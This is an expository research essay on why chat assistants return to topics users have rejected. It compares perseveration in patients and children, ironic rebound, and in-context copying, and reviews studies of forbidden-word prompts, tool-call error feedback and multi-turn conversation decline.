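Patients often break a rule they can describe correctly. *Perseveration happens!* quotes the neurologist Jason Brown, who wrote that many researchers had seen frontal-lobe patients describe the correct action without being able to change what they did. Some of these patients could discuss their own failures on the card-sorting test.

The psychologist Philip Zelazo and colleagues found a similar gap in three-year-olds. In their test, a child sorts pictures by colour, and the experimenter then announces a new game of sorting them by shape. Many three-year-olds can correctly say where the trucks go in the shape game, but when handed a red truck, they still put it with the red things. This test is closer to the CV dialogue than the adult test is, because the experimenter states the new rule outright, as the user did.

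In *Active versus latent representations*, Morton and Munakata (2002) used neural network models to explain this behaviour as a competition between two kinds of memory. Active memory, which depends on the prefrontal cortex, holds the current rule. Latent memory, which depends on regions further back in the brain, is a bias from earlier experience. The models perseverated when active memory of the new rule was too weak to overcome the latent bias towards the old one.

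*Prefrontal cortex and dynamic categorization tasks* describes a computer model with a similar division. Learned connection weights link each stimulus to a response, and activity in the frontal part of the model favours the features that currently matter. A signal based on dopamine stabilises or disrupts that activity depending on the model's performance. The model reproduced the different effects of damage to two areas of the frontal cortex, which is some evidence that the division helps explain real brains.

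Morton and Munakata argue that the gap between what children know and what they do may be partly an illusion. Asking where the trucks go involves only shape, so it creates no conflict with the old rule of sorting by colour. Sorting a red truck does create a conflict, because its colour prompts the old response. A weak memory of the new rule could be enough to answer the question but not to sort the truck. If so, children should also make more mistakes when asked where red trucks go, because that question involves colour.

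Agreeing to drop a topic is similarly easy for an assistant. Right after the user says to drop the meditation, an acknowledgement is the obvious reply, and hardly any other reply is likely. Three turns later, the context still describes a stressed job hunter, and a friendly tip about meditation would be a natural way to end the reply. The earlier agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether the rejection will have any effect by then.

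A model's agreement to drop a topic is in one respect weaker evidence of understanding than a patient's or a child's answer. A child who says where the trucks go has at least applied the new rule to a case, but a model could have learned in post-training to write "Understood" after any correction, without applying it. An apology after the model returns to the topic is not much better evidence. D.W. also noticed his errors, but only after he had made them, and noticing them did not prevent the next one.

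But stating a rule can sometimes help. Nilsson and colleagues cite evidence that people with schizophrenia do better at set-shifting when experimenters prompt them to put their decisions into words. Timing may explain the difference, since the patients described their decisions as they made them, whereas the assistant agreed several turns in advance. If so, a model should return to a topic less often when it restates the rejection just before replying.

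Latent and active memory correspond only roughly to a language model's weights and its context. A child can pick up the habit of sorting by colour within a few minutes, but a model's weights do not normally change during a conversation, so any habit stored in them must have been there beforehand. The suggestion of meditation and the user's rejection of it are both in the context.

The theory therefore predicts that models will mostly return to topics they already favoured, and will keep raising them even if a researcher deletes the earlier suggestion. The phone-agent experiment in *Visible but Not Avoided* fits this, since its models kept favouring their own failed edits even without the history. But a strong habit in the weights would also raise the baseline rate, so such a habit better explains why a model frequently mentions a topic than why a conversation makes the topic more likely.

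### Two kinds of perseverative error

People make one of the two perseverative errors in the card-sorting table less often than the other, though the two look equally bad. On the third card, the person repeats both the shape and the key card that have just proved wrong, which Kopp and colleagues call a repetitive error. On the fourth card, the person still sorts by shape, but the shape and the key card are new, so the error is non-repetitive. Schmerwitz and Kopp gave an online version of the test to 489 students and found that they made fewer repetitive errors than non-repetitive ones. Kopp's group had first noticed this difference in neurological inpatients and then found it in two samples of healthy people, where it was about half a standard deviation.

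Schmerwitz and Kopp treat the result as evidence against the supervisory theory. They reason that a situation with a new shape and a new response is less routine, so supervision should be stronger and errors rarer, but errors were more common. They propose that a repeated situation brings back a memory of what the person did and how it turned out. Someone who sees stars again remembers choosing the two green stars and being told that this was wrong.

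Kopp and colleagues had already tested a simpler explanation, that people inhibit either the feature or the response that has just failed. They gave 40 students a version of the test in which the key cards changed position at random, so that the feature and the response could each repeat without the other. The reduction in errors depended on both repeating together, which suggests that people remember the combination. Under the simpler explanation, either repetition alone should have reduced errors.

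This evidence favours Kopp's theory, but less strongly than readers might infer from the reported probability of more than 0.999, which compares only two hypotheses. Kopp's group also developed its theory to explain this very effect. The supervisory theory may not make the prediction that Schmerwitz and Kopp assign to it. Norman and Shallice did not discuss repeated cards, and both kinds of error come immediately after negative feedback, when supervision should be active.

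Kopp's theory implies that a chatbot should return to a rejected topic less often when the new request resembles the one that led to the rejection. The user rejected meditation after asking for help with the opening paragraph, so a second request about that paragraph should be fairly unlikely to bring meditation back, while a request about a cover letter or an interview should be more likely to. The theories based on lingering activity or triggers suggest the opposite, because a similar request is a better cue for the old response. Researchers could test this by ending the same conversation with either a similar request or a different one.

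### Limits of the comparison

Much of the evidence for the clinical theories comes from lesions. Clinicians can compare a patient with healthy people and relate the difference to the site of the damage. A language model has no lesion and no healthy earlier state to compare it with, so a finding about the frontal lobes doesn't show where in a model the cause lies. A comparison of behaviour is still possible, because three-year-olds, students and people eating dessert perseverate without lesions.

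Patients and models also differ in memory. A person sorting cards has to remember what the examiner said, and a patient may go wrong because their memory of the new rule has faded. Unless the harness has cut the old turns, a model still has both the suggestion and the rejection in its context, and the question is how much each affects the reply.

Similar errors can have different causes, even in people. Nilsson and colleagues list Parkinson's disease, autism, Alzheimer's disease, depression, Huntington's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia among the conditions associated with poor performance on tests of cognitive flexibility. They think these conditions might share an underlying fault, but also that the tests may be too crude to tell different faults apart. If a sorting test cannot identify the cause of a person's errors, a similar error by a chatbot is very weak evidence that it has the same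 cause as a person's.

Some possible causes in a model have no close match in these theories. When the user rejects the suggestion, the rejection puts the word "meditation" into the context again. This is more like ironic rebound, where trying not to think of something brings it to mind, than like anything in a sorting test. Training may also have rewarded the model for offering wellbeing advice, whereas D.W. had not been rewarded for saying "pepper".

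## First explanation: naming a topic to reject it keeps it active

A user who says "Drop the meditation" has to say "meditation", and the word then stays in the context for the rest of the conversation. According to the first explanation, this extra mention is why the model returns to the topic. The explanation has three premises: a rejection names the topic, a name in the context raises the topic's probability, and the words of rejection lower that probability by less than the name raised it. If all three are true, rejecting a topic makes the model more likely to return to it, and the user would do better to ignore it.

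If naming meditation added 0.7 nats to its log-probability in a later reply and the prohibition removed 0.5, the net gain of 0.2 nats would make meditation about 22% more likely. If the prohibition removed 0.9 nats instead, meditation would become about 18% less likely, even though naming it still added 0.7. Researchers therefore have to measure both effects, which takes three versions of the same text: one without the word, one that only mentions it and one that forbids it.

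### The white bear

The idea comes from experiments on people. In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked participants to try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. A 2025 review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, describes the standard version of the experiment. Two groups spend a few minutes thinking and signal whenever they think of a white bear, but only one group has to suppress the thought. Then both groups may think about anything. The suppressing group usually thinks of white bears less often than the other group at first and more often afterwards, which psychologists call ironic rebound. If a second task occupies their attention (a "cognitive load"), they think of white bears more often even while they are suppressing the thought.

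Wegner's theory of ironic processes, summarised in *No sound is more distracting*, attributes this to two mental processes. An operating process searches for other things to think about, while a monitoring process checks for failures. The monitor can detect thoughts of a white bear only by keeping the idea of one available. When the operating process stops, the monitor remains sensitive to the idea, and the thought comes back more often.

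A 2001 meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, found a small to moderate rebound effect that varied with the thought and with how researchers measured the rebound. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, note that earlier meta-analyses consistently found rebound but mostly found no increase in the thought during suppression. Their study therefore tested Wegner's proposal that the immediate increase depends on cognitive load.

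There is also some doubt about what the participants were doing. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* points out that "try not to think" could mean blocking the thought, replacing it with another or daydreaming, and that these strategies differ in how well they work. Longer training may not cause rebound. In a 2023 experiment reported in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, people practised suppressing specific fears. Three months later, the benefit over untrained fears had faded, but the suppressed fears had not become more vivid or easier to recall.

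In the standard experiment, both groups have to signal when they think of a white bear, so both have heard the words "white bear". Any difference between them must come from the instruction to suppress the thought, which is important when applying the result to language models.

The argument for a similar process in models is that a model can avoid a word only if it somehow represents which word to avoid. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues this about models that see an answer and must write out reasoning without revealing it. It argues that checking each new word against the answer keeps the answer active and pulls the reasoning towards it. This is an interpretation of the models' behaviour, and the three premises can be accepted without it. A name could keep its influence simply because the model continues to read it.

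### What a name does

Most rejections name their topic, but a topic can return even after a rejection that doesn't name it. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, the ten scripted refusals contain phrases such as "someone else" and "anyone else", and none mentions a therapist or a crisis line. The later request to change the subject doesn't mention them either, yet referrals often came back after it.

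The second premise has better support. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave more probability to words that had just appeared in its context, whether or not they were relevant. When the researchers asked the model where Greece is, a preceding sentence about yellow bananas made "yellow" a more likely answer. Even a single random word, "Promotion", became more likely after it appeared. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the finding as a claim about averages, that any word in the context has a higher mean log-probability with the context than without it, though the word's log-probability could still fall in a particular conversation.

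Larger models still show this effect, but whether it weakens or strengthens with size depends on relevance. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured it in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In one family of models, the boost from a related sentence fell from 7.06 at 111 million parameters to 3.90 at 13 billion, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Meditation is related to a stressful job search, so its pull would presumably weaken as models grow. These models are small by current standards and weren't trained as assistants, so the figures are only weak evidence of how strong the pull is in a current chatbot.

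### The white-bear study of nine models

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to two models with 20 billion parameters. Its dataset, ReboundBench, contains about 5,000 prompts built from a template. A typical prompt asks for something about farm animals, adds "Do not mention sheep" and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of distractor text. The researchers measured the probability of "sheep" as the next word.

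The three types of distractor were text on the same topic, grammatical filler with little content, and repetition of the surrounding text. Averaged over the nine models and the range of lengths, the excess probability was about 2.7 bits for on-topic text, 2.2 for filler and 1.5 for repetition, where each bit is a doubling of the probability. Mann and colleagues conclude that on-topic distractors cause the strongest rebound, but the ranking is unstable, since this was true in only five of the nine models. GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound with any distractor.

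Their detailed results also show nearly the opposite of their claim that rebound intensifies as distractors get longer. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and distractor, the excess had already fallen to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the distractors. If the same thing happens in chat, an assistant is most likely to return to the topic immediately after the rejection, while it is agreeing with the user, and much less likely to do so three turns later.

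The baseline is a more serious problem. The researchers measured the excess against the word's probability after the longest distractors, where they assume the instruction has lost most of its effect. But those prompts also contain "Do not mention sheep", only further back. The experiment therefore compares a recent mention with a distant one, and "sheep" might be more likely soon after any sentence about sheep.

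They also ran a neutral version of each prompt, which omits the instruction. This removes both "do not" and "sheep", so a difference between the versions could come from either. The experiment lacks a prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them, such as "My uncle keeps sheep." Without it, nobody can tell whether the prohibition strengthened the effect of mentioning sheep, left it unchanged or weakened it slightly without cancelling it.

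The same problem affects the search for a mechanism. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers disabled the attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer) one at a time to see how each affected the forbidden word. Typically, 15 to 20 of the more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The strongest suppressors were around layers 8 to 13 and the strongest amplifiers around layers 12 to 17. However, a head that copies any recent noun would also count as an amplifier here, and the study did not test a permitted noun to rule this out.

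### Forbidding compared with mentioning

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to making the missing comparison. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the same request, such as to describe an Arctic environment, and either added nothing, told it to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether a concept is present.

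At the last layer, the probes gave a mean score of 0.26 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.85 when it forbade the concept and 0.87 when it asked for it. Forbidding the concept therefore made it much easier to detect than leaving it out, as the first explanation requires. But the score was slightly lower than when the prompt asked for the concept, so there was no overall sign of Wegner's stronger effect, in which trying to suppress a thought makes it more active than concentrating on it would.

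The trace also didn't make the model more likely to name the concept. The concept appeared in 10.0% of outputs without any instruction and in none under the prohibition. The zero may be too low, because the researchers excluded outputs that broke the rule, and 33 of the 408 outputs are missing from that condition. But even if all 33 broke the rule, the rate would be about 8%, which is no higher than the rate without an instruction.

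Outputs written under the prohibition were very slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than outputs written with no instruction, but further from it than outputs written under an unrelated prohibition, such as "Do not mention flowers." The small shift is therefore poor evidence that the banned idea was influencing the outputs. Ramnauth and Scassellati also compared the prohibition with an order to use the word, but a passing mention would have been a fairer control.

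Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trace in Claude models. The researchers asked each model to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. In most models, the representation of that word was stronger than usual even when the model was told not to think about it, though weaker than when it was told to. In the Claude 3 models, the representation was still stronger than usual at the final layer, which determines the next word. In Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer, so a topic can evidently stay active inside a model without leading the model to mention it.

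### Semantic Gravity Wells

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of how forbidding a word changes its probability. The experiments use one open 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 2,500 prompts that each have one natural single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model answered each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. Rana drew 16 answers per prompt under the instruction, 40,000 in all. The current version of the paper corrects several errors in the first and reports only rerun experiments.

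Rana gives the name semantic pressure, or P₀, to the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it. A curve fitted to the 40,000 answers relates this to the chance of breaking the rule:

violation probability = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·P₀), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

For a word with P₀ = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.67 and the formula gives about 6%. For P₀ = 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and the formula gives about 39%. The table compares the formula's results at the middle of each range with the violations Rana counted.

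| Probability without the prohibition (P₀) | Prompts | Violations counted | Formula at mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

The prohibition fails most often for obvious answers, but it also reduces their use the most. A word that the model would otherwise give nine times in ten still appears about four times in ten when prohibited. This isn't rebound, because the prohibition makes the word less likely, even though it often fails. The formula describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around them.

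Rana then looked at the 624 prompts on which the model's most likely answer still contained the forbidden word. In 27.2% of them, the instruction had raised the word's probability, as the first explanation predicts. In 39.9%, it had lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out of the answer. In the remaining 32.9%, it had made little difference. The instruction also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of the prompts on which the model obeyed. Naming and forbidding the word therefore made it more likely in about 16% of all 2,500 prompts.

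To see where the failures arise, Rana estimated which word the model would choose if its processing stopped at each of its 28 layers. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability, whether the model went on to obey or not. The two cases diverged in layers 22 to 27. Among prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the word's final probability without the instruction was 0.94 for prompts where the model failed and 0.93 for those where it obeyed. With the instruction, it was 0.86 where the model failed and 0.22 where it obeyed.

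In those last layers, attention lowers the probability of the forbidden word, while the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, raise it. When the model failed, attention lowered the probability less and the feed-forward networks raised it more. Rana therefore describes most failures as suppression that never takes effect in the final layers, so the instruction doesn't stop a word the model was already going to produce.

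The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. The simpler explanation, that the model attends to "Paris" and overlooks "do not", therefore does not account for the failures. The first version of the paper did not include the comparison with successes.

One experiment seems to give priming a larger role, but it counts failures at low P₀, where priming is common, at twice their actual share. When Rana replaced the model's late internal state with the state from the run without the instruction, the forbidden word became less likely in failures, as if the instruction had been promoting it. Rana drew equal numbers of failures from each range of P₀ for this test, whereas 70% of all failures come from the highest range.

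Those low-probability cases matter most for chat, since a rejected topic such as meditation will often have a baseline rate of a few percent. Among the 1,004 prompts with a P₀ below 0.2, the instruction lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.02 where the model obeyed and raised it by an average of 0.41 in the 62 cases where it failed. Overall, the probability rose by an average of less than 1 percentage point. The prohibition therefore didn't help on average, and it occasionally made the word much more likely. The drops were small partly because a probability that starts near zero has little room to fall. Like the white-bear study, the experiment also has no prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

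### Newer models

Tests published in 2026 mostly show that prohibitions work, even though they name what they forbid. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian, describing a word without using five related ones. When the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, only 25% to 34% of descriptions avoided them by chance. Listing them raised the figure to 91% for Gemma 3 4B and to 72% for GPT-OSS-20B, or 97% if GPT-OSS-20B could reason first.

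A larger experiment, reported in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on their tendency to call characters Elara or Elias. One prompt asked for no clichéd names without listing any, and another listed the model's 20 favourite names and banned them. If naming kept names active, the second prompt should have worked less well than the first.

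The list worked far better than the vague request. The researchers measured the probability that two characters picked at random share a name. With the list, the part of this probability due to each model's usual names fell from 0.070 to 0.002. The measure depends on the square of each name's frequency, so those names appeared roughly 80% less often. The vague request slightly increased overall repetition in 13 of the 20 models, though the average change could be due to chance.

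The ban had side effects. Models repeatedly used other names instead, such as Hemlock in Gemma's stories. Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters, began naming them much more often and called 78 of them Zorvath. The list had kept it from using the forbidden names but had apparently prompted it to name characters in general. An assistant told to "Drop the meditation" could similarly stop mentioning meditation and suggest breathing exercises instead.

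### From a forbidden word to a rejected topic

These experiments put the prohibition in the same prompt as the task, and most of them score single words. Castricato and colleagues tested whole conversations, with the ban in an instruction at the start. Of the four models they tested without extra training, only OpenHermes-7B mentioned the topic more often when told to avoid it, and the increase was small. A 13-billion-parameter version of it showed no change, and Llama-2-13B-Chat mentioned the topic less often (25%, down from 33%), as did GPT-4. Three of the four models therefore don't fit the paper's introductory claim that naming a topic makes a model more likely to mention it, even when the model is told not to. There seems to be no published test that rejects a topic partway through a conversation with current flagship models and compares the effect with that of simply mentioning the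 topic.

The distance between the rejection and the later reply could strengthen the first explanation. If the influence of "drop" faded faster than that of "meditation", the assistant would comply at first and return to the topic a few turns later, much as people return to a thought when they stop suppressing it. This would be the explanation's best account of the CV dialogue. The white-bear study varied the distance, but it had no prompt that only mentioned the word, so it can't show which influence fades faster.

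The earlier conversation counts against this explanation. In Rana's experiment, the prohibition was the only place in the prompt where the forbidden word appeared. The assistant in the CV dialogue had already used the word before the user rejected the topic, so the rejection probably raised the topic's probability by less than a first mention would.

A direct test would keep the assistant's suggestion the same and change only the user's reply. The user would say "Drop the meditation" in one version, say "Drop that" in another, and mention meditation in passing without rejecting it in a third. If the first explanation is right, the model should return to meditation more often after "Drop the meditation" than after "Drop that". If the two rates were the same, naming the topic would not be the cause, and the assistant's earlier suggestion would be a more likely cause.

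## Second explanation: the model copies its own earlier words

In the CV dialogue, the assistant recommends meditation before the user rejects it, and the recommendation stays in the context alongside the rejection. According to the second explanation, the model returns to the topic because it copies its own earlier words. If so, how much the assistant wrote about meditation matters more than how the user phrased the rejection.

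Copying here means a model's tendency to give more probability to text already in its context. The yellow bananas in the previous section were a simple case, where a word became more likely just because it had appeared. A model's own replies could have a stronger effect, since they are longer and closely resemble what it writes next.

### How copying works

Some attention heads copy from earlier text. When the latest word has appeared before, such a head attends to what followed it and makes the same continuation more likely. Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who studied these heads in 2022, call them induction heads. If an assistant has written "ten minutes of meditation" and later writes "ten minutes of", an induction head will raise the probability of "meditation". This usually improves prediction, because documents often repeat names and set phrases. Other heads suppress copying, so the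 result depends on the balance between the two kinds.

Copying can also make further copying more likely. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, gave a model a sentence such as "I love oranges" up to a hundred times in a row and recorded how likely it was to write each word again. One earlier copy raised the probability for more than 90% of the words. The probability kept rising with almost every further copy before levelling off, even when the sentence was a string of random words.

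Sentences that started with a higher probability became more probable faster as they were repeated, and levelled off at a higher probability. A model mostly generates text to which it assigns a high probability, so Xu and colleagues conclude that a model is especially prone to repeating itself. Their model had only 750 million parameters and no training as an assistant, and they were trying to explain word-for-word loops. Still, the result is a reason to expect an assistant's own suggestion to influence it more than the same words from somebody else.

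### Why the assistant's words may outweigh the user's

Suppose the assistant suggested meditation in a paragraph that included advice on posture and breathing and used the word "meditation" four times. The user repeats the word once when rejecting the suggestion, and the assistant may well use it again when agreeing, so most of the mentions are the assistant's own.

Earlier replies also serve as examples. A model that reads a few questions with their answers tends to answer the next question in the same manner, which researchers call few-shot learning. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that models treat their own past replies as such examples, whether or not the replies were good. The instruction "Drop the meditation" doesn't give the model a better reply to imitate.

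Some evidence comes from experiments that remove or shorten the assistant's earlier replies. In the conversation about plotting code, the model had carried a setting from UMAP over to t-SNE. When Huang and colleagues deleted the earlier reply, the model wrote correct t-SNE code. That is one conversation, but they also noticed that four models, including GPT-5.2, tended to rehash earlier replies instead of dealing with the new prompt. When they replaced each old reply with a one-sentence summary, the median new reply became about 25% shorter.

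Telling a model to ignore the assistant's words may not cancel their influence. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft had a second model work out what the user wanted and tell the assistant. When the second model could read the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, the assistant was less accurate on two of three tasks than it was with no help. Telling the second model to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap.

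In most of these experiments GPT-5 mini played both parts, so the problem isn't limited to old or tiny models. However, the researchers chose difficult test items, which probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary conversation. The second model may also have accepted the assistant's mistaken reasoning rather than copied its words.

### When an error message makes the error more likely

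The most precise measurement of copying comes from software agents, which are models that act by writing commands, called tool calls, for their harness to run. When a call fails, the harness usually adds the call and the error message to the context and has the model continue. The error message resembles a user's rejection because it explicitly marks what the model just wrote as wrong.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this record makes the model less likely to write the same call again. The main test used a simulated office with twelve tools for jobs such as finding contacts and sending messages. Gumaan took correct calls and broke each in a fixed way, for example by labelling a person's name "contact_name" where the tool expected "name", so all the models faced the same kinds of mistake. Gumaan then measured the probability each model assigned to the broken call in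 different contexts, without having the model generate anything.

The main measure is the corrective gain, G:

G = log p(call | context before the failure) − log p(call | context with the call and its error message)

The gain is positive if the record made the failed call less likely, as intended, and negative if it made the call more likely.

Recording a failed call adds both its words and a report of the failure to the context. To separate the effects of the two, Gumaan used a third context, in which the harness returns a neutral "Call recorded."

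copying term = log p(call | call and neutral reply) − log p(call | context before the failure)

meaning term = log p(call | call and error message) − log p(call | call and neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −G. If the model acted on the error message, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term.

The table shows an example calculated from the average changes for SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model in the study. The starting value of −15 is invented.

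| What the context contains | Log-probability of the failed call | Probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the call | −15.00 | About 1 in 3.3 million | |
| The call and "Call recorded." | −3.33 | 3.6% | +11.67 (copying) |
| The call and its error message | −1.09 | 34% | +2.24 (meaning) |

The corrective gain is −15.00 − (−1.09) = −13.91 nats, and copying accounts for 84% of the change. The error message raised the probability further, when it should have brought it back down.

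The gain was negative for all six models, which ranged from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and for each model it was negative in at least 90% of cases. It averaged −17.38 nats, or about −1.03 nats per token of the call, so a typical token became 2.8 times as likely. The copying term made up 83% of the total.

Gumaan also compared the probability of the failed call with those of the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. If the models had always chosen the most likely next token, they would have produced the exact failed call in an average of 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. The rate after the failure was between 27% and 43% for the three SmolLM2 models and between 0% and 3% for the other three.

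Copying also raised the probability of the correct call, because it shares most of its words with the failed call. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.30 nats on average, about 13 nats less than the failed call's.

On tool calls, the meaning term was positive for every model. Gumaan suggests that an error message has to repeat the names of the tool and the faulty argument to explain the mistake, which resembles the first explanation. The error message was also longer than the neutral reply, but padding the neutral reply to the same length lowered the average meaning term only from 2.84 to 2.43 nats.

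A second test used faulty Python programs. The meaning term was slightly negative, so the real error messages did discourage the three models tested from writing the same program again. But the copying term was typically about 61 times as large, so this effect was evidently too weak to matter.

Further tests on two of the models varied how the harness recorded the failure. A much more detailed error message made no measurable difference. A second failure of the same call raised the call's log-probability by another 3.33 nats, but a third added only about 0.7, a levelling off like the one Xu and colleagues saw. Placing the failure before the steps that had succeeded lowered the log-probability by only 0.88 nats, so the failed call kept most of its effect after the model had moved on to other steps.

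When one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, worked through 24 tasks by itself, 31% of its failed actions exactly repeated one that had already failed. Copying can't be the only reason, because the model repeated itself even more when the harness deleted the failed calls from its context. A model that made a mistake once is often likely to make it again without any copying, just as a chatbot may suggest meditation as often as it would have if it had never mentioned it before.

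### Attention to earlier replies

Wan and colleagues looked for a trace of this imitation in the model's attention. They found that as a model writes each token of a reply, it attends unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. This pattern appears as a diagonal line on a chart of attention between the new reply and an old one. They call the associated tendency to imitate past replies conversational inertia.

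The share of attention going to earlier replies grew steadily as the conversation got longer. Some growth is expected, because each round adds another reply. But each round also adds another user message, and the share going to user messages stayed about the same. The share going to the system prompt, which holds the task's instructions, fell.

Diagonal attention links matching positions in the replies, rather than matching words as an induction head does, and it was strong even when the wording differed. It may therefore reflect the structure of a reply more than its topic. In the CV dialogue, the first reply edited some text and then gave a wellbeing tip, and the reply that returned to meditation had the same structure. A model repeating that structure would need a tip to end with, and it could reuse the earlier suggestion.

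Wan and colleagues trained a model to prefer the actions it chose when it could see less history, and found that diagonal attention fell while performance rose. They do not claim to have shown that diagonal attention causes poor performance. The training could have improved performance in some other way, with the change in attention as a side effect.

Their maze experiment is better evidence about cause because it changed the history directly. Agents started from the same position with four earlier moves written into the context. For some agents, these moves headed efficiently towards that position, and for the others they went right, left, right, left. Agents with the looping history did much worse over the next 60 steps.

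This was true even when the harness showed the agent only its last six steps, so the planted moves soon dropped out of its context. By then the agent had made poor moves of its own, and it kept imitating those. A rejected topic might persist in the same way. If the assistant mentions meditation in an apology and again in a later tip, the model can copy from those replies even after the harness has cut the original suggestion.

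### Early assumptions that persist

Models also reuse their own earlier words in conversations where the user hasn't explicitly rejected anything. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take Jay to be ready for the snowball fight, and may not mention the melting until the end.

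In more than 200,000 simulated conversations covering six kinds of task, all 15 models did worse when the instructions were split across several messages, with an average drop of 39%. When the same pieces were sent in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording accounted for little of the drop. Splitting the instructions across messages made the models' best runs only modestly worse, but it more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs.

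Laban and colleagues attribute part of the problem to models answering too soon. Such a model fills in missing details with guesses, then builds on its first answer when the real details arrive. In the mathematics and programming tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model gave its first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64.4 when it did so in the last fifth. Models that answered early could try again after each new detail, so missing information does not fully explain their lower scores. But nobody assigned models to answer early or late, and the tasks that draw early answers may be harder in other ways.

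The length of the answers is also consistent with this explanation. Answers grew with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instructions. Even correct programs were 27% longer. Laban and colleagues attribute the extra length to earlier assumptions that the model failed to remove, much like the distance setting left over from UMAP.

The effect persists in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on these models, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks. Laban expects larger losses with real users who change their minds, but the test cannot confirm this because its simulated users never changed theirs.

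Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the cause is instead a misunderstanding between user and model about what the user wants. If that were the only cause, deleting the assistant's replies should not help much, because the user's messages would be as easy to misunderstand as before. But deleting the replies recovers much of the lost accuracy, according to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*. Both explanations could be partly right, with a misunderstanding causing the first wrong answer and the model then repeating it by copying its own words.

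### Objections

Gumaan's models are very small. Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell from 21.69 nats at 135 million parameters to 11.67 at 1.7 billion, while the meaning term hardly changed. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero corrective gain at about 38 billion parameters, and current flagship models are probably larger than that. But leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the figure. The results for GPT-5 mini and the retest of newer models suggest that large models still rely on their earlier replies, though neither test separated copying from other influences.

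Unlike a topic, a tool call is also a long, fixed string, so once a model has written the first few tokens, an induction head can supply the rest, whereas "meditation" can turn up in a new sentence with no matching words before it. Post-training also gives models a lot of practice following users' instructions, so "Drop the meditation" may have a much stronger meaning term than an error message does. But it takes a much smaller boost to bring back a topic than to repeat a tool call. In the invented figures for the CV dialogue, meditation goes from 3 runs in 100 to 12, which would require the two terms to add up to only about 1.4 nats.

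A topic's return in new words is harder to explain. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept urging outside help without ever sending the same reply twice, which copying exact strings cannot explain. The model would also have to copy ideas or the structure of a reply, and the evidence for that is weaker. Diagonal attention between differently worded replies offers some support, but it doesn't show that a topic carries over.

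Copying also doesn't easily explain the CV dialogue, where the model brought up meditation again after two replies without it. If the model imitates its recent replies, those two should have made a third without meditation more likely. Perhaps the original suggestion was still the best match for a friendly closing line. But then the explanation depends partly on what the model tended to write anyway, as well as on its earlier words.

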